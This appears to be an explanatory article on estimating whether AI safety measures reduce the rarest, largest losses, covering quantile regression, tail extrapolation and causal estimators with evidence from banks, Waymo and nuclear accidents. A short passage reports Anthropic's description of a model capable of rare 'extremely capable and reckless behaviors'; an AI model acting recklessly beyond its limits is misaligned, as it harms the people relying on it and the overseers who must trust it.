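The check loss can also score predictions. In *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions via Quantile Regression*, Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) used recordings of German highway traffic to train neural networks to predict how hard the driver behind an automated vehicle might brake or accelerate. On new data, the networks' check loss was only 2% lower at the median than that of a model that assumed a bell curve, but 14% lower at the 99.9th percentile. The bell curve was therefore adequate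 for ordinary driving but noticeably worse for rare behaviour. The study predicted behaviour rather than losses, and Tee and colleagues warn that extreme quantiles are difficult to estimate because the data there are so sparse.

### How to read a plot of quantile effects

Researchers usually plot the percentile on the horizontal axis and the estimated effect on the vertical axis. *Work from Home during the COVID-19 Pandemic* has a typical layout, with a grey band for the confidence intervals of the quantile effects and a flat line for the average effect from ordinary regression. For a safety measure, with percentiles from the 10th to the 99th, the most useful patterns to look for are:

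- **A flat line below zero.** The measure reduces losses by the same number of dollars at every percentile.
- **A line that falls further and further below zero.** The dollar reduction is larger for larger losses. A measure that halves every loss would produce this pattern, since it saves $500 where the loss was $1,000 and $5 million where it was $10 million.
- **A line that dips below zero and comes back to it on the right.** The measure reduces ordinary losses and leaves the largest ones alone.
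- **A line that ends above zero.** The largest losses have grown, or the analyst has compared only the incidents that remain.

It helps to also plot the percentage changes, where halving every loss gives a flat line at −50%. In the table of deployments, for example, the effect in dollars is largest at the 99th percentile, but the percentage effect is largest for the deployments with small losses. Percentages don't work where the loss without the measure is zero, so the left side of the plot may have to stay in dollars. In *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, Cope and Labbi tested a similar distinction in bank data, using quantile regression to see whether firm size and region only shift the distribution of losses or also stretch it.

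The confidence band usually widens towards the right, where there are fewer observations. If it includes zero at the 99th percentile, the measure may have no effect there, or there may be too few large losses to detect one. Two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other isn't, so the analyst should test the difference directly.

One example of such a test is a health study, *Within-person associations of reallocating recreational screen time to moderate-to-vigorous physical activity*, which estimates how university students' daily depression scores change when they replace screen time with exercise. The estimated change was −0.35 points at the 10th percentile (with a confidence interval that included zero), −1.70 at the median and −3.82 at the 90th percentile. A separate test confirmed that the effects differed across percentiles, which the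 average effect alone would not have shown.

### Whose 95th percentile?

A regression with controls measures something slightly different from a simple comparison of percentiles. Suppose 95% of an AI company's deployments are customer-service chatbots and 5% are agents with access to payment systems. In a year at the 95th percentile for its type, a chatbot loses $10,000 and an agent loses $10 million. A safety measure halves the chatbots' losses and leaves the agents' losses unchanged.

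If the regression controls for system type, the 95th percentile refers to a bad year for a system of that type. The measure's effect there is a conditional quantile effect, which for chatbots is a 50% reduction. But a regulator may care about the worst 1% of all deployments, which would probably be almost entirely agents. The unconditional quantile effect, measured at the 99th percentile of the whole population, would be almost zero. A regulator who used the chatbot coefficient to estimate the effect on the company's largest losses would greatly overestimate it.

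A customer deciding whether to add the measure to a chatbot needs the conditional effect, while an insurer or regulator worried about total exposure usually needs the unconditional one. *Effect of Income Heterogeneity on Valuation of Mortality Risk in Taiwan* similarly argues that decision makers are often interested in the outcome distribution without conditioning on other characteristics.

Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, show how the two differ mathematically. Their example is the effect of union membership on wages, but the formula carries over. If a share p of deployments has the safety measure, and q is the quantile of losses across all deployments, then the change in q for a small increase in p is

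dq/dp = [P(X > q, with the measure) − P(X > q, without it)] / f(q)

where X is the loss per deployment and f(q) is the density of losses at q. The conditional effect is a difference between two quantiles, whereas this formula starts from a difference between two exceedance probabilities.

Suppose that half of all deployments have the measure and that the 95th percentile of losses across all deployments is $1 million. Of the deployments with the measure, 3% lose more than that, compared with 7% of those without it. About 0.5% of all deployments lose between $1 million and $1.1 million, so the density of losses near the 95th percentile is roughly 0.05 per million dollars. Then dq/dp, the rate at which the 95th percentile changes with the share of deployments that have the measure, is −0.04/0.05, or −$0.8 million. Raising that share from 50% to 60% would lower the 95th percentile by about $80,000.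 This assumes that the measure caused the difference between 3% and 7%, which may not be true if more careful companies are more likely to adopt it.

### An effect on a quantile is not an effect on an incident

Even with a randomised trial, we can't tell from a quantile effect alone what the measure did to any particular deployment. Koenker explains that we almost never observe the same subject both with and without a treatment. To read a quantile effect as an individual effect, we have to assume "rank invariance", meaning that a deployment at the 95th percentile of losses without the measure would also have been at the 95th percentile with it.

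This assumption could easily fail for safety measures. Suppose an automatic shutdown prevents five of the ten $10 million incidents in the example but causes five new ones for other customers, because it sometimes interrupts payments halfway through. There are still ten $10 million incidents, so the quantile effects at the top are zero. Fixing the shutdown could halve the number of large losses, but only an investigation of the individual incidents would reveal the problem.

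The distinction matters much less to an insurer that covers the whole portfolio, because its payments depend on how many large losses occur, not on which customers suffer them.

### What to do when severity is only a rating

Unless each level of a severity scale has a dollar range, subtracting one rating from another doesn't give a meaningful quantile effect.

Exceedance rates still work, as long as the ratings are in the right order and raters apply them consistently. If raters gave the three sizes of incident in the example a 1, a 2 and a 3, the rate of incidents rated 1 or higher would fall by 76%, the rate of those rated 2 or higher would fall by 36%, and the rate of those rated 3 would not change. These are the same figures as in the table with dollar thresholds. But the average rating per incident would rise from 1.11 to 1.30, so it would be misleading in the same way as the average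 loss.

Quantiles of ratings are also meaningful if they aren't subtracted. Koenker points out that any transformation that preserves order maps each quantile of the original values to the same quantile of the transformed values. The rating of the 95th percentile loss is therefore the 95th percentile of the ratings, which isn't true of averages. An analyst can say that the 95th percentile deployment's rating fell from 4 to 3, but not that its harm fell by a quarter.

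If deployments differ in ways other than the safety measure, the analyst can fit a separate logistic regression at each cutoff, with one for whether a deployment had any incident rated 2 or higher, one for 3 or higher, and so on. Ordered logistic regression is more common and uses all the ratings at once, but its standard form assumes that the measure changes the odds by the same factor at every cutoff. It therefore can't show whether the measure affects large losses as much as small ones.

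### Do banks' past losses predict their tail losses?

Banking has much better loss data than AI, and researchers have used quantile regression there to study a similar question. *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (Curti and Migueis, 2016) examines whether a bank's past operational losses predict its very bad years as well as its average ones. Operational losses include those from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and processing mistakes.

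Their data came from 31 large US bank holding companies that took part in the Federal Reserve's 2015 stress tests, with losses going back as far as 2000. The outcome was a bank's total operational loss in a year, counting every event of at least $20,000. Using yearly totals avoids the problem described above, because a year without a large loss stays in the data. The 240 bank-years had an average loss of $831 million and a median of $114 million, so the distribution was very skewed.

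Curti and Migueis used summaries of each bank's earlier losses as predictors, including the average total per year, the average number of losses above $100,000 per year and the average size of those losses. They also used a 95th percentile simulated with a simplified version of the models banks use to set capital. They ran ordinary regressions for the average and quantile regressions for the 95th percentile, and checked the 90th and 99th percentiles in an appendix. The main regressions also controlled for the bank's equity and liabilities, its risk-management rating from the Federal Reserve, and recessions, which reduced the sample to 220 bank-years.

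The number of past losses was the most reliable predictor. The table shows the increase in a bank's next-year loss associated with averaging one more loss above $100,000 per year.

| Part of the distribution | Without controls | With controls | p-value with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $1.7m | $1.9m | below 0.01 |
| 90th percentile | $7.2m | $2.5m | 0.06 |
| 95th percentile | $11.3m | $4.6m | 0.06 |
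| 99th percentile | $12.3m | $7.2m | 0.01 |

A bank that had ten more such losses a year in the past than a similar bank could expect to lose about $19 million more in an average year and about $46 million more in a one-in-20 year. The dollar effects grow steadily towards the tail, which the average alone would not show.

The average total, the average size and the simulated 95th percentile did worse, and with controls they no longer predicted the 95th percentile of future losses. When Curti and Migueis also allowed each bank to have its own baseline, all three had negative coefficients, meaning that larger past losses went with smaller future ones. They attribute this to the short record, in which a bank rarely has two huge losses, so the years after one look good by comparison. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to judge AI developers by their worst incident so far.

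The estimates in the tail are fragile. Only about two of the 220 bank-years lie beyond the 99th percentile, so a few terrible years could have produced the estimate there. At the 95th percentile, the effect of one more past loss ranged from $2.7 million to $4.6 million, depending on the controls and the weighting. The estimate was even less stable when Curti and Migueis separated losses above $1 million from smaller ones. One more large loss per year was associated with a reduction of $232 million at the 95th percentile, but a small change to the weighting shrank this to $48 million, which was no longer statistically significant. The numbers of small and large losses were 94% correlated, so the regression had little information to separate their effects.

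An effect can also be larger in dollars in the tail without being larger in percentage terms. *The information value of past losses in operational risk* (Curti and Migueis, 2023) analyzed about 300,000 loss events at 38 banks, using quarterly totals on a logarithmic scale. A 1% increase in the number of past losses was associated with similar increases in the expected quarterly loss (0.85%) and in the 95th percentile (0.89%), which represents very bad quarters. A 1% increase in the average size of past losses was associated with a larger increase in the 95th percentile (0.98%) than in the expected loss (0.39%), although the estimate for the 95th percentile was much less certain.

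Curti and Migueis think that frequent losses are a sign of weak controls, a poor risk culture or a large appetite for risk, and that these also cause the big losses. They say they are not claiming that past losses cause future ones. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a bank or an AI company could shrink its tail by preventing small losses.

If they are right, the effect of preventing small losses depends on how a company does it. Better supervision of everyone who can move money might reduce both small and large losses. An automatic filter that blocks routine errors in an AI system might reduce only the small ones, which would make the number of incidents a worse predictor of the tail.

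## Can a safety measure's effect on the rarest losses be estimated?

In a record of 500 AI incidents, about 25 losses are above the 95th percentile and five are above the 99th. The expected number above the 99.9th percentile is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the record contains none. An estimate of the 99.9th percentile taken directly from these data is just the largest recorded loss, which is more likely than not to be below the true value. Estimating a safety measure's effect on such rare losses therefore requires extrapolating from smaller ones, and small errors in the estimated shape of the tail can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

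### Where quantile regression stops working

Standard confidence intervals for an estimated quantile are unreliable when only a handful of losses lie beyond it. These intervals are based on a normal distribution for the estimation error, but Chernozhukov (2005), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, showed that the error this far out in the tail follows a different distribution, which depends on the shape parameter ξ.

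*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) gives a rule of thumb that the normal theory needs at least 30 observations beyond the quantile being estimated. With 500 incidents, the highest quantile that meets this requirement is the 94th percentile. A regression needs 30 observations beyond the quantile for each coefficient, so one with only an intercept and the safety measure needs 60, which lowers the limit to the 88th percentile. Controlling for three more characteristics makes the comparison fairer but lowers the limit to the 70th percentile, where losses are more ordinary.

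Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend a special kind of subsampling to estimate the error in an extreme percentile. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work because resampling the record can never produce a loss larger than the largest one in it. For example, the 99th percentile of 500 incidents has five losses beyond it. The analyst could draw many random subsamples of 72 incidents, where five losses lie beyond the 93rd percentile. The full record gives a much more precise estimate of the 93rd percentile than of the 99th, so the analyst can compare the subsamples' 93rd percentiles with it. After rescaling, the differences show how far off the estimate of the 99th might be.

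This gives valid intervals for the 99th percentile, though they can be very wide. Chernozhukov and colleagues extrapolate to estimate quantiles so high that less than one loss in the sample is expected to exceed them.

### Extrapolating past the largest loss

Let Q(1 − p) be the loss that a share p of incidents exceeds. If the tail follows a power law from there on, the loss that a smaller share p′ exceeds is

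Q(1 − p′) = Q(1 − p) × (p/p′)^ξ

Suppose a safety measure contains incidents without preventing any, so it is fair to compare percentiles of loss per incident. The measure lowers the 95th percentile from $400,000 to $200,000 but raises ξ from 0.7 to 1.0.

| Percentile | Loss without the measure | Loss with the measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | $400,000 | $200,000 | −50% |
| 99th | $1.2m | $1.0m | −19% |
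| 99.5th | $2.0m | $2.0m | 0% |
| 99.9th | $6.2m | $10m | +62% |
| 99.99th | $31m | $100m | +223% |

The two curves cross where (p/p′)^0.3 = 2, which is close to the 99.5th percentile. The measure makes losses beyond that point worse, but only two or three of 500 incidents would lie there, so a company could honestly report that the measure halves large losses.

A measure could plausibly have this effect. When damage compounds, ξ is proportional to the average time to discovery. An automatic shutdown might stop most faults early but also make staff less watchful. If the faults it missed then took 43% longer to discover on average, ξ would rise from 0.7 to 1.0.

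If the measure also prevents incidents, the analyst should compare losses that are equally rare per task. Suppose it prevents half of all incidents, regardless of size. Without the measure, one in 1,000 incidents still causes a loss above $6.2 million. With it, an equally rare loss is one exceeded by one in 500 of the remaining incidents, or $5 million. The measure now reduces the loss at this level, and the curves cross only at about one in 2,000 of the original incidents.

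### How a small error in ξ reverses the conclusion

The $10 million figure depends on ξ being exactly 1.0. If ξ were 0.8, the 99.9th percentile with the measure would be $4.6 million, or 26% less than without it. The measure lowers this percentile only if ξ is below about 0.88.

An error of this size is normal. With 500 incidents in each group and the threshold at the 95th percentile, k = 25 losses lie above the threshold. The Hill estimator's standard error is ξ/√k, which is 0.2 for the group with the measure.

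Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, prove that the relative error in an extrapolated quantile is approximately the error in ξ times ln(p/p′). Going from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile, ln(p/p′) is 3.9. Including the smaller uncertainty in the starting quantiles Q₀ and Q₁, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the groups is about

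√[(ξ₀² + ξ₁²)/k] × √[1 + (ln(p/p′))²]

where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for without and with the measure. In the example this is 0.99, so the 95% interval for the effect at the 99.9th percentile runs from a 77% reduction to an elevenfold increase.

The opposite mistake is also likely. If the measure halves every loss and ξ is 0.7 in both groups, about one in five studies with 500 incidents per group would still estimate a higher 99.9th percentile with the measure than without it.

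### Adding causal inference

So far the two groups have differed only in the safety measure. In real data they usually differ in other ways too. Deuber and colleagues were among the first to combine a correction for such differences with extrapolation. Applied to AI deployments, with Y as the loss and X as the deployment's other characteristics, their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each deployment's propensity score π(X), which is the probability that a deployment with those characteristics has the measure.
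2. Weight each deployment with the measure by 1/π(X) and each one without it by 1/(1 − π(X)). If only a fifth of agents with payment access have the measure, each of those counts five times.
3. Calculate the weighted quantile Q(1 − p) for each group, along with a weighted Hill estimate of ξ.
4. Extrapolate both quantiles to 1 − p′ and subtract.

With n deployments in total, the "causal Hill estimator" for the group with the measure is

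ξ̂₁ = (1/np) × Σ [1/π(Xᵢ)] × ln(Yᵢ/Q₁(1 − p))

where the sum covers the deployments in that group with losses above Q₁(1 − p).

The method assumes that X includes everything that affects both the losses and the decision to adopt the measure. Every kind of deployment must have some chance of adopting the measure and some chance of not adopting it, and one deployment's use of the measure must not affect another's losses. Both tails must be heavy and approach a power law quickly enough.

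Deuber and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 observations. Their 90% intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time, even at quantiles with less than one expected observation beyond them. An older bootstrap method did much worse at those quantiles. However, the most extreme quantiles tested had about 0.6 to 0.7 expected observations beyond them, so the tests provide little evidence about extrapolating much further. The largest ξ tested was 0.57, whereas the estimates for financial losses from cyber incidents correspond to values between about 0.87 and 1.56. If ξ is similar for AI losses, no one has shown that these intervals work for them.

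Deuber and colleagues applied the method to real data on the wages of 805 American men, 432 of whom had gone to college. The estimated effect of college on hourly wages kept growing from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile. At the highest two of the four percentiles they examined, the intervals were considerably narrower than those from the older bootstrap, partly because the method assumes a power law. They acknowledge that they cannot verify that their controls are sufficient, and mention cognitive ability as a factor the controls may miss.

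### Weaker assumptions about the tail

The assumption that both tails are heavy fits poorly if a safety measure imposes a hard limit on losses. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) replaces the power law with the generalised Pareto distribution, which allows for such a limit. It also combines information from many quantile levels in one equation, which makes the estimate more stable.

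In their tests with 1,000 observations and heavy tails, the mean squared error at the most extreme quantile was 57% to 85% lower than with the causal Hill estimator. When both tails were normal, it was 96% lower because the causal Hill estimator wrongly extrapolated a power law.

The test most relevant to the crossing example had a ξ of 1/2 in one group and 1/3 in the other. In that test, the new method underestimated the effect at the most extreme quantile by more than a third on average. The causal Hill estimator overestimated it by much less on average, but its estimates varied so much that its mean squared error was more than twice as high. Neither method seems safe to rely on alone for judging whether a measure has changed the shape of the tail.

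The choice of what to count as a loss can also distort Deuber and colleagues' estimate. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that adding the same constant to every outcome changes the estimate but not the true quantile effect. For example, if every incident also required a $100,000 investigation, both 95th percentiles in the crossing example would rise by $100,000. With the same values of ξ, the estimated effect at the 99.9th percentile would then rise from $3.8 million to $7.3 million, although the investigation costs the same in both groups.

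Yu and colleagues extrapolate from the gap between two quantiles instead:

Q(1 − p′) = Q(1 − p) + [Q(1 − b) − Q(1 − p)] × [(p/p′)^ξ − 1] / [(p/b)^ξ − 1]

Here b is a second share, small but still within the range of the data. The constant cancels in the gap, and the estimate of ξ doesn't depend on it either. In simulations with 5,000 observations, the new method's estimates stayed stable as the constant grew, while the earlier method's drifted. Until analysts agree on which costs to include in an AI loss, this seems a useful check on any result.

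### Measuring the response to a large shock

Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, instead study how much a policy changes the outcome when an extreme event happens. They measure the size of the event, U, separately from the outcome, Y. For a hurricane, U might describe the storm and Y the damage. For AI, U could be the number of customers that a fault in a shared model reaches, and Y the resulting loss.

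The simple average effect during events larger than t can grow without limit as t increases, so they divide it by a power of t:

θ = limit of E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) / t^a, given U > t] as t grows

Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the policy. A negative θ means the policy makes the outcome less sensitive to extreme events. For example, with a = 1 and θ = −$200 per customer, a safeguard would reduce the expected loss from a fault that reaches more than 10,000 customers by about $2 million.

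The main assumption is that expected outcomes grow in proportion to t^a once events are large enough. Tan and colleagues offer two estimators, one of which combines propensity scores with a model of the outcome. They report that the estimators perform well on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

This approach suits shared AI failures because it separates how far a fault spreads from how much damage it does to each customer. A safeguard inside one company may reduce the damage there without affecting the spread. But the approach requires data on U, which public databases rarely include.

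### When a method should refuse to answer

All the extrapolation formulas give a number even if the tail has no stable shape. *Stop Suppressing the Tail* (Uehara, 2026) proposes an estimator that can return no extrapolated value. It is designed for treatments that come in degrees. For AI, such a treatment might be the share of an agent's actions that a person reviews.

At each treatment level, the method estimates ξ with seven different cutoffs, from the largest 4% of outcomes to the largest 20%. If the estimates vary too much, it reports no result for that level. If fewer than 70% of levels pass this check, it reports no results for any level. Otherwise, for each level that passes, it reports ξ, extreme quantiles, and the average loss beyond those quantiles.

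In simulations, the method's estimates of the one-in-1,000 outcome had an average error 11% lower than quantile regression's, but its error for the one-in-100 outcome was about 10% higher. This fits the general pattern that extrapolation helps only where the data are too sparse to use directly. The method correctly classified all six heavy-tailed distributions, while an approach based on quantile regression got only one right. But the method classified none of the four light-tailed distributions correctly, so I would not treat a "heavy" result as strong evidence of a heavy tail.

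Uehara highlights that the method ruled out extrapolation for French motor-insurance claims. This doesn't show that extrapolation would fail in euros, because the test used the logarithms of the claims, and the logarithm of a power-law loss has an exponential tail. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its thresholds for ruling out extrapolation are somewhat arbitrary. Allowing a method to give no estimate is still a good principle, because an analyst with 25 large losses should be able to say that the data don't support an answer.

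### Why AI incidents are difficult to compare

A safety measure can look more effective than it is if careful companies are more likely to adopt it, and less effective if companies with riskier systems are. Weighting by the propensity score can correct for these differences only if the data include them, and incident databases rarely describe a company's other controls.

Companies may also take on riskier uses after adopting a measure, for example by giving an agent access to payments because it now has a spending monitor. Whether to adjust for this depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know how the monitor affects losses for a given use should compare agents with the same access. But if a regulator wants to know how losses change when companies adopt monitors, the riskier uses are part of the effect, and controlling for them would leave that part out.

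Li and Castro-Camilo face a similar choice in their study of extreme rainfall in the Austrian Alps, which compares 1995–2020 with 1950–1980. They control for atmospheric circulation but not for local temperature, because climate change affects rainfall partly through warming.

Uehara argues that confounding doesn't affect ξ, because when a group mixes several kinds of deployment, the kind with the heaviest tail eventually dominates, whatever its share. This is mathematically correct but of little help with a few hundred incidents. Suppose that losses have a ξ of 0.5 for chatbots and 1.0 for agents, and both start at $10,000. If agents cause 10% of incidents, they cause most losses above about $90,000, and one in 45 incidents is that large. If they cause 0.1%, they cause most losses only above about $10 million, and one in 500,000 incidents is that large. Two groups with different shares of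 agents would therefore appear to have different values of ξ in any realistic record.

Estimates of extreme quantiles can be confounded even in theory. In Uehara's simulation of a confounded treatment, the unweighted estimates showed the treatment's effect in the wrong direction. Weighting reduced the error by 63%, but the simulation included the variable that caused the confounding.

A different problem arises when a developer releases a new safeguard together with a new model. If everyone on the new model has the safeguard and nobody on the old one does, the propensity score is always 0 or 1. The weights for the missing comparisons are then undefined, and no amount of data can separate the safeguard's effect from the model's.

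Incidents at one provider are also not independent. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that extreme events rarely occur close together, but one fault in a shared model can cause hundreds of losses in a day. Suppose each fault causes ten incidents and the correlation between their losses is 0.5. The 500 incidents then give about as much information as 91 independent ones, because the variance of the mean loss is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large.

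Safeguards can affect companies that don't have them. If a filter makes criminals switch to unprotected companies, losses rise in the comparison group, and the filter appears to prevent more harm than it does.

### Which studies would help?

The most convincing design is a randomised trial. A provider could randomly assign customers on the same model to a new safeguard or the existing one, so that nobody loses protection they already have. Randomisation keeps differences in company caution and model version from biasing the comparison, and Li and Castro-Camilo's method can then be used without propensity scores. Randomising customers is better than randomising tasks because an agent's mistake in one task can cause a loss in the next.

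If the provider wants everyone to have the safeguard soon, it can instead randomise the order in which customers get it. For example, it could divide customers into ten groups and switch the safeguard on for one more group each month. In any month, the analyst can compare customers who already have the safeguard with those who are still waiting, while both use the same model. The main drawback is that the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard. Large losses that take many months to be discovered may be missing from the data by then, so the provider should keep recording losses from the trial period long after the rollout.

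Neither design makes incidents independent. If a fault reaches both groups, the comparison is still fair, but the analyst should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole faults instead of individual incidents. To detect criminals switching targets, the provider would have to randomise larger units, such as industries or regions, which leaves far fewer to compare.

The standard error formula gives a rough estimate of how many incidents such a trial would need. The table uses the crossing example, with an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance level. These estimates assume independent incidents, an exact power law above the 95th percentile, and a measure that prevents no incidents.

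| What the trial should detect | Losses above the 95th percentile, per group | Incidents per group |
|---|---|---|
| The 95th percentile falls by half | 25 | 500 |
| ξ rises from 0.7 to 1.0 | 130 | 2,600 |
| The 99.9th percentile rises from $6.2m to $10m | 830 | 16,500 |

A trial large enough to show that a measure reduces ordinary large losses would therefore need to be about 33 times as large to show that it increases the rarest ones. If each fault causes ten incidents, correlated as described above, the sample size in the last row rises to about 91,000 incidents per group.

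If the measure instead halves every loss and ξ is 0.7 in both groups, confirming the reduction at the 99.9th percentile takes about 5,200 incidents per group. An analyst who assumes that ξ is the same in both groups needs only about 320 per group, but that assumption rules out any crossing in advance.

The public record on AI falls far short of these numbers. Even the commercial cyber database that Eling and colleagues used had only 5,789 usable losses. That would be just enough to detect the change in ξ if half the companies had been randomly assigned a safeguard, but they had not.

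A large AI provider might be able to run a trial with 33,000 incidents, which would require 33 million tasks at the earlier example's invented rate of 1,000 incidents per million tasks. The provider would have to count every incident, but it would need exact loss amounts only for the largest 5%, or about 1,650 incidents.

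## Do safety measures reduce small losses and leave catastrophic ones?

Nobody seems to have run a trial large enough to show whether a safety measure reduces the largest AI losses as much as the small ones. The existing evidence is mixed, and it comes from banks, incident records, driverless cars, one AI developer's account of its own model, and older industries such as nuclear power. Compared with human drivers, driverless cars have reduced serious crashes even more than minor ones. Nuclear accidents after 1980, however, had a lower median cost but a much heavier tail.

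### Banks that invested in AI

*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) studied 36 large US bank holding companies between 2010 and 2018. It used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve on 259,408 losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events, and measured AI investment by the share of a company's employees with AI skills. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, operational losses were 24% higher relative to assets, or about $12 million more per quarter for the median bank. *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, by the same authors, reports a 4% rise in losses for a 10% rise in AI investment, but the main regression in the full paper implies a rise of only about 1.5%.

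The increase includes the largest losses. The table, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, shows how many more losses of each size were associated with one standard deviation more AI investment. Loss size is measured as a share of the bank's assets.

| Losses counted | Increase in their number |
|---|---|
| All losses of at least $20,000 | 17% |
| Largest 10% | 22% |
| Largest 5% | 27% |
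| Largest 1% | 30% |

The percentage increase is larger towards the tail, although McLemore and Mihov didn't test whether these percentages differ by more than chance. The pattern is flatter in dollars, with losses in the top 1% rising by about 25% and all other losses together by about 22%. More AI investment therefore seems to go with more losses of every size, rather than with fewer small losses and more large ones.

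AI investment may well have caused the increase in losses. Banks that already hired from universities with strong AI research found it easier to recruit AI staff later, and when McLemore and Mihov used only the differences in AI investment that came from this advantage, the estimated effect doubled. Losses rose about a year after the investment and then seemed to return to normal, which suggests temporary problems with adopting AI. But most of this AI use predates the spread of large language models, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI agents.

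Good risk management is a safety measure, although investing in AI is not. McLemore and Mihov had an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 17 of the banks. More AI investment went with higher losses at banks below the median on this index and with lower losses at banks above it.

The test covered only total losses, so it doesn't directly show an effect on the tail, but the size of the gap suggests one. For each standard deviation increase in AI investment, the change in quarterly losses was about $146,000 per $1 billion of assets lower at the well-managed banks than at the others. Across all 36 banks, losses outside the top 1% averaged only about $51,000 per $1 billion. Small losses alone could hardly produce a gap that large, so if the effect is real, good risk management must have reduced some of the largest losses.

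It is less certain that the result is real, because it is barely statistically significant, the index stops in 2013, and a few terrible quarters at one or two of the 17 banks could have produced it.

### Incidents without human oversight

Human oversight is probably the most common safety measure for AI systems. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Martin Eling's 2026 study found that the rate of physical harm in the OECD's incident records was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones.

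Physical harm could be half as common in supervised incidents as in unsupervised ones even if human oversight did nothing to reduce it. Companies don't remove oversight at random, and the systems that run without it may be the ones that can physically hurt people. Suppose half of all incidents with vehicles and robots cause physical harm, compared with 1% of incidents with office software, and oversight changes neither figure. If vehicles and robots account for 30% of the unsupervised incidents and 13% of the supervised ones, physical harm occurs in 15.7% of the unsupervised incidents and 7.4% of the supervised ones, a ratio of more than two.

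The records also leave out the incidents that supervisors prevented, so the comparison could miss a large benefit of oversight. Eling presents these figures as descriptive.

Physical harm also differs from severe harm, since it includes a bruise from a warehouse robot but excludes a $1 billion trading loss. Even if oversight had a causal effect on physical harm, its effect on the largest losses would remain unknown.

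### Driverless cars, by severity of crash

The best data on AI incidents by severity come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human driving in the same cities, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
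|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The most severe category in the table shows the largest reduction. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and with so few crashes, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%. The estimate has risen with mileage. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 85%, from a peer-reviewed paper covering about 56 million miles. Waymo reported 92% in a later update and 94% at 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). The reduction in crashes with any injury stayed at 82% in the last three updates.

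Differences in reporting probably don't explain the pattern. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police. For crashes with any injury, the human rate is corrected for this underreporting. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%, and the contrast with serious crashes would be larger.

These figures compare an AI driver with human drivers, so they don't show the effect of any particular safety measure. They are more useful as an example of how to report such an effect, by giving how often incidents exceed fixed levels of severity.

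The comparison also doesn't cover the worst possible losses, such as those from a faulty software update that makes hundreds of cars crash on the same day. It leaves out motorways, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for example, a driver who was no safer would still have a 7% chance of covering 271 million miles without one.

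### A better-behaved model with worse failures

Misbehaviour can also become rarer while its consequences get worse. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview comes close to describing this. It says the model appeared to be better aligned with its developer's intentions than any other Anthropic had released, but that it was also much more capable than any earlier model and people used it more autonomously.

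Anthropic explains that a model like Claude Mythos can carry the greatest alignment risk because of "rare, but when they occur, extremely capable and reckless behaviors," as quoted in Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The newsletter *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Anthropic still considered the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models.

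Anthropic's claims are compatible with a rise in expected harm, but they contain no loss amounts and come from the company that built the model. They also can't be used to separate the effects of better training and greater capability. The same training on a weaker model might have reduced harm of every size.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best-known historical case for the idea that safety measures don't reduce catastrophic losses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collects 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 and adds up the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and $6 million per death. It compares losses above $20 million before and after 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

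| | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses above $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median of these losses | $283 million | $77 million |
| Tail | Roughly exponential | Power law, α between 0.5 and 0.6 |

The median fell by a factor of 3.7, slightly more than the 3.5 in the paper's abstract. The power law's tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents.

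Wheatley and colleagues write that moderate losses became rarer while extreme ones became more frequent. They suggest that the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island may explain this. Operators introduced full-scale control-room simulators, risk models for individual plants and new emergency instructions. They add that in other complex systems, better control tends to lead to fewer small events but more large ones.

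The change in the distribution looks real, but there are good reasons to doubt this explanation.

Better reporting could account for part of the lower median, because the record before 1979 may be missing moderate accidents. Wheatley and colleagues concede that reporting probably improved. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports 0.55 recorded incidents a year before Three Mile Island and 3.6 a year between then and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. More reactors explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it. But for the two medians to be equal, the earlier record would have to be missing about 30 losses between $20 million and $77 million, which is a lot compared with the 44 it contains.

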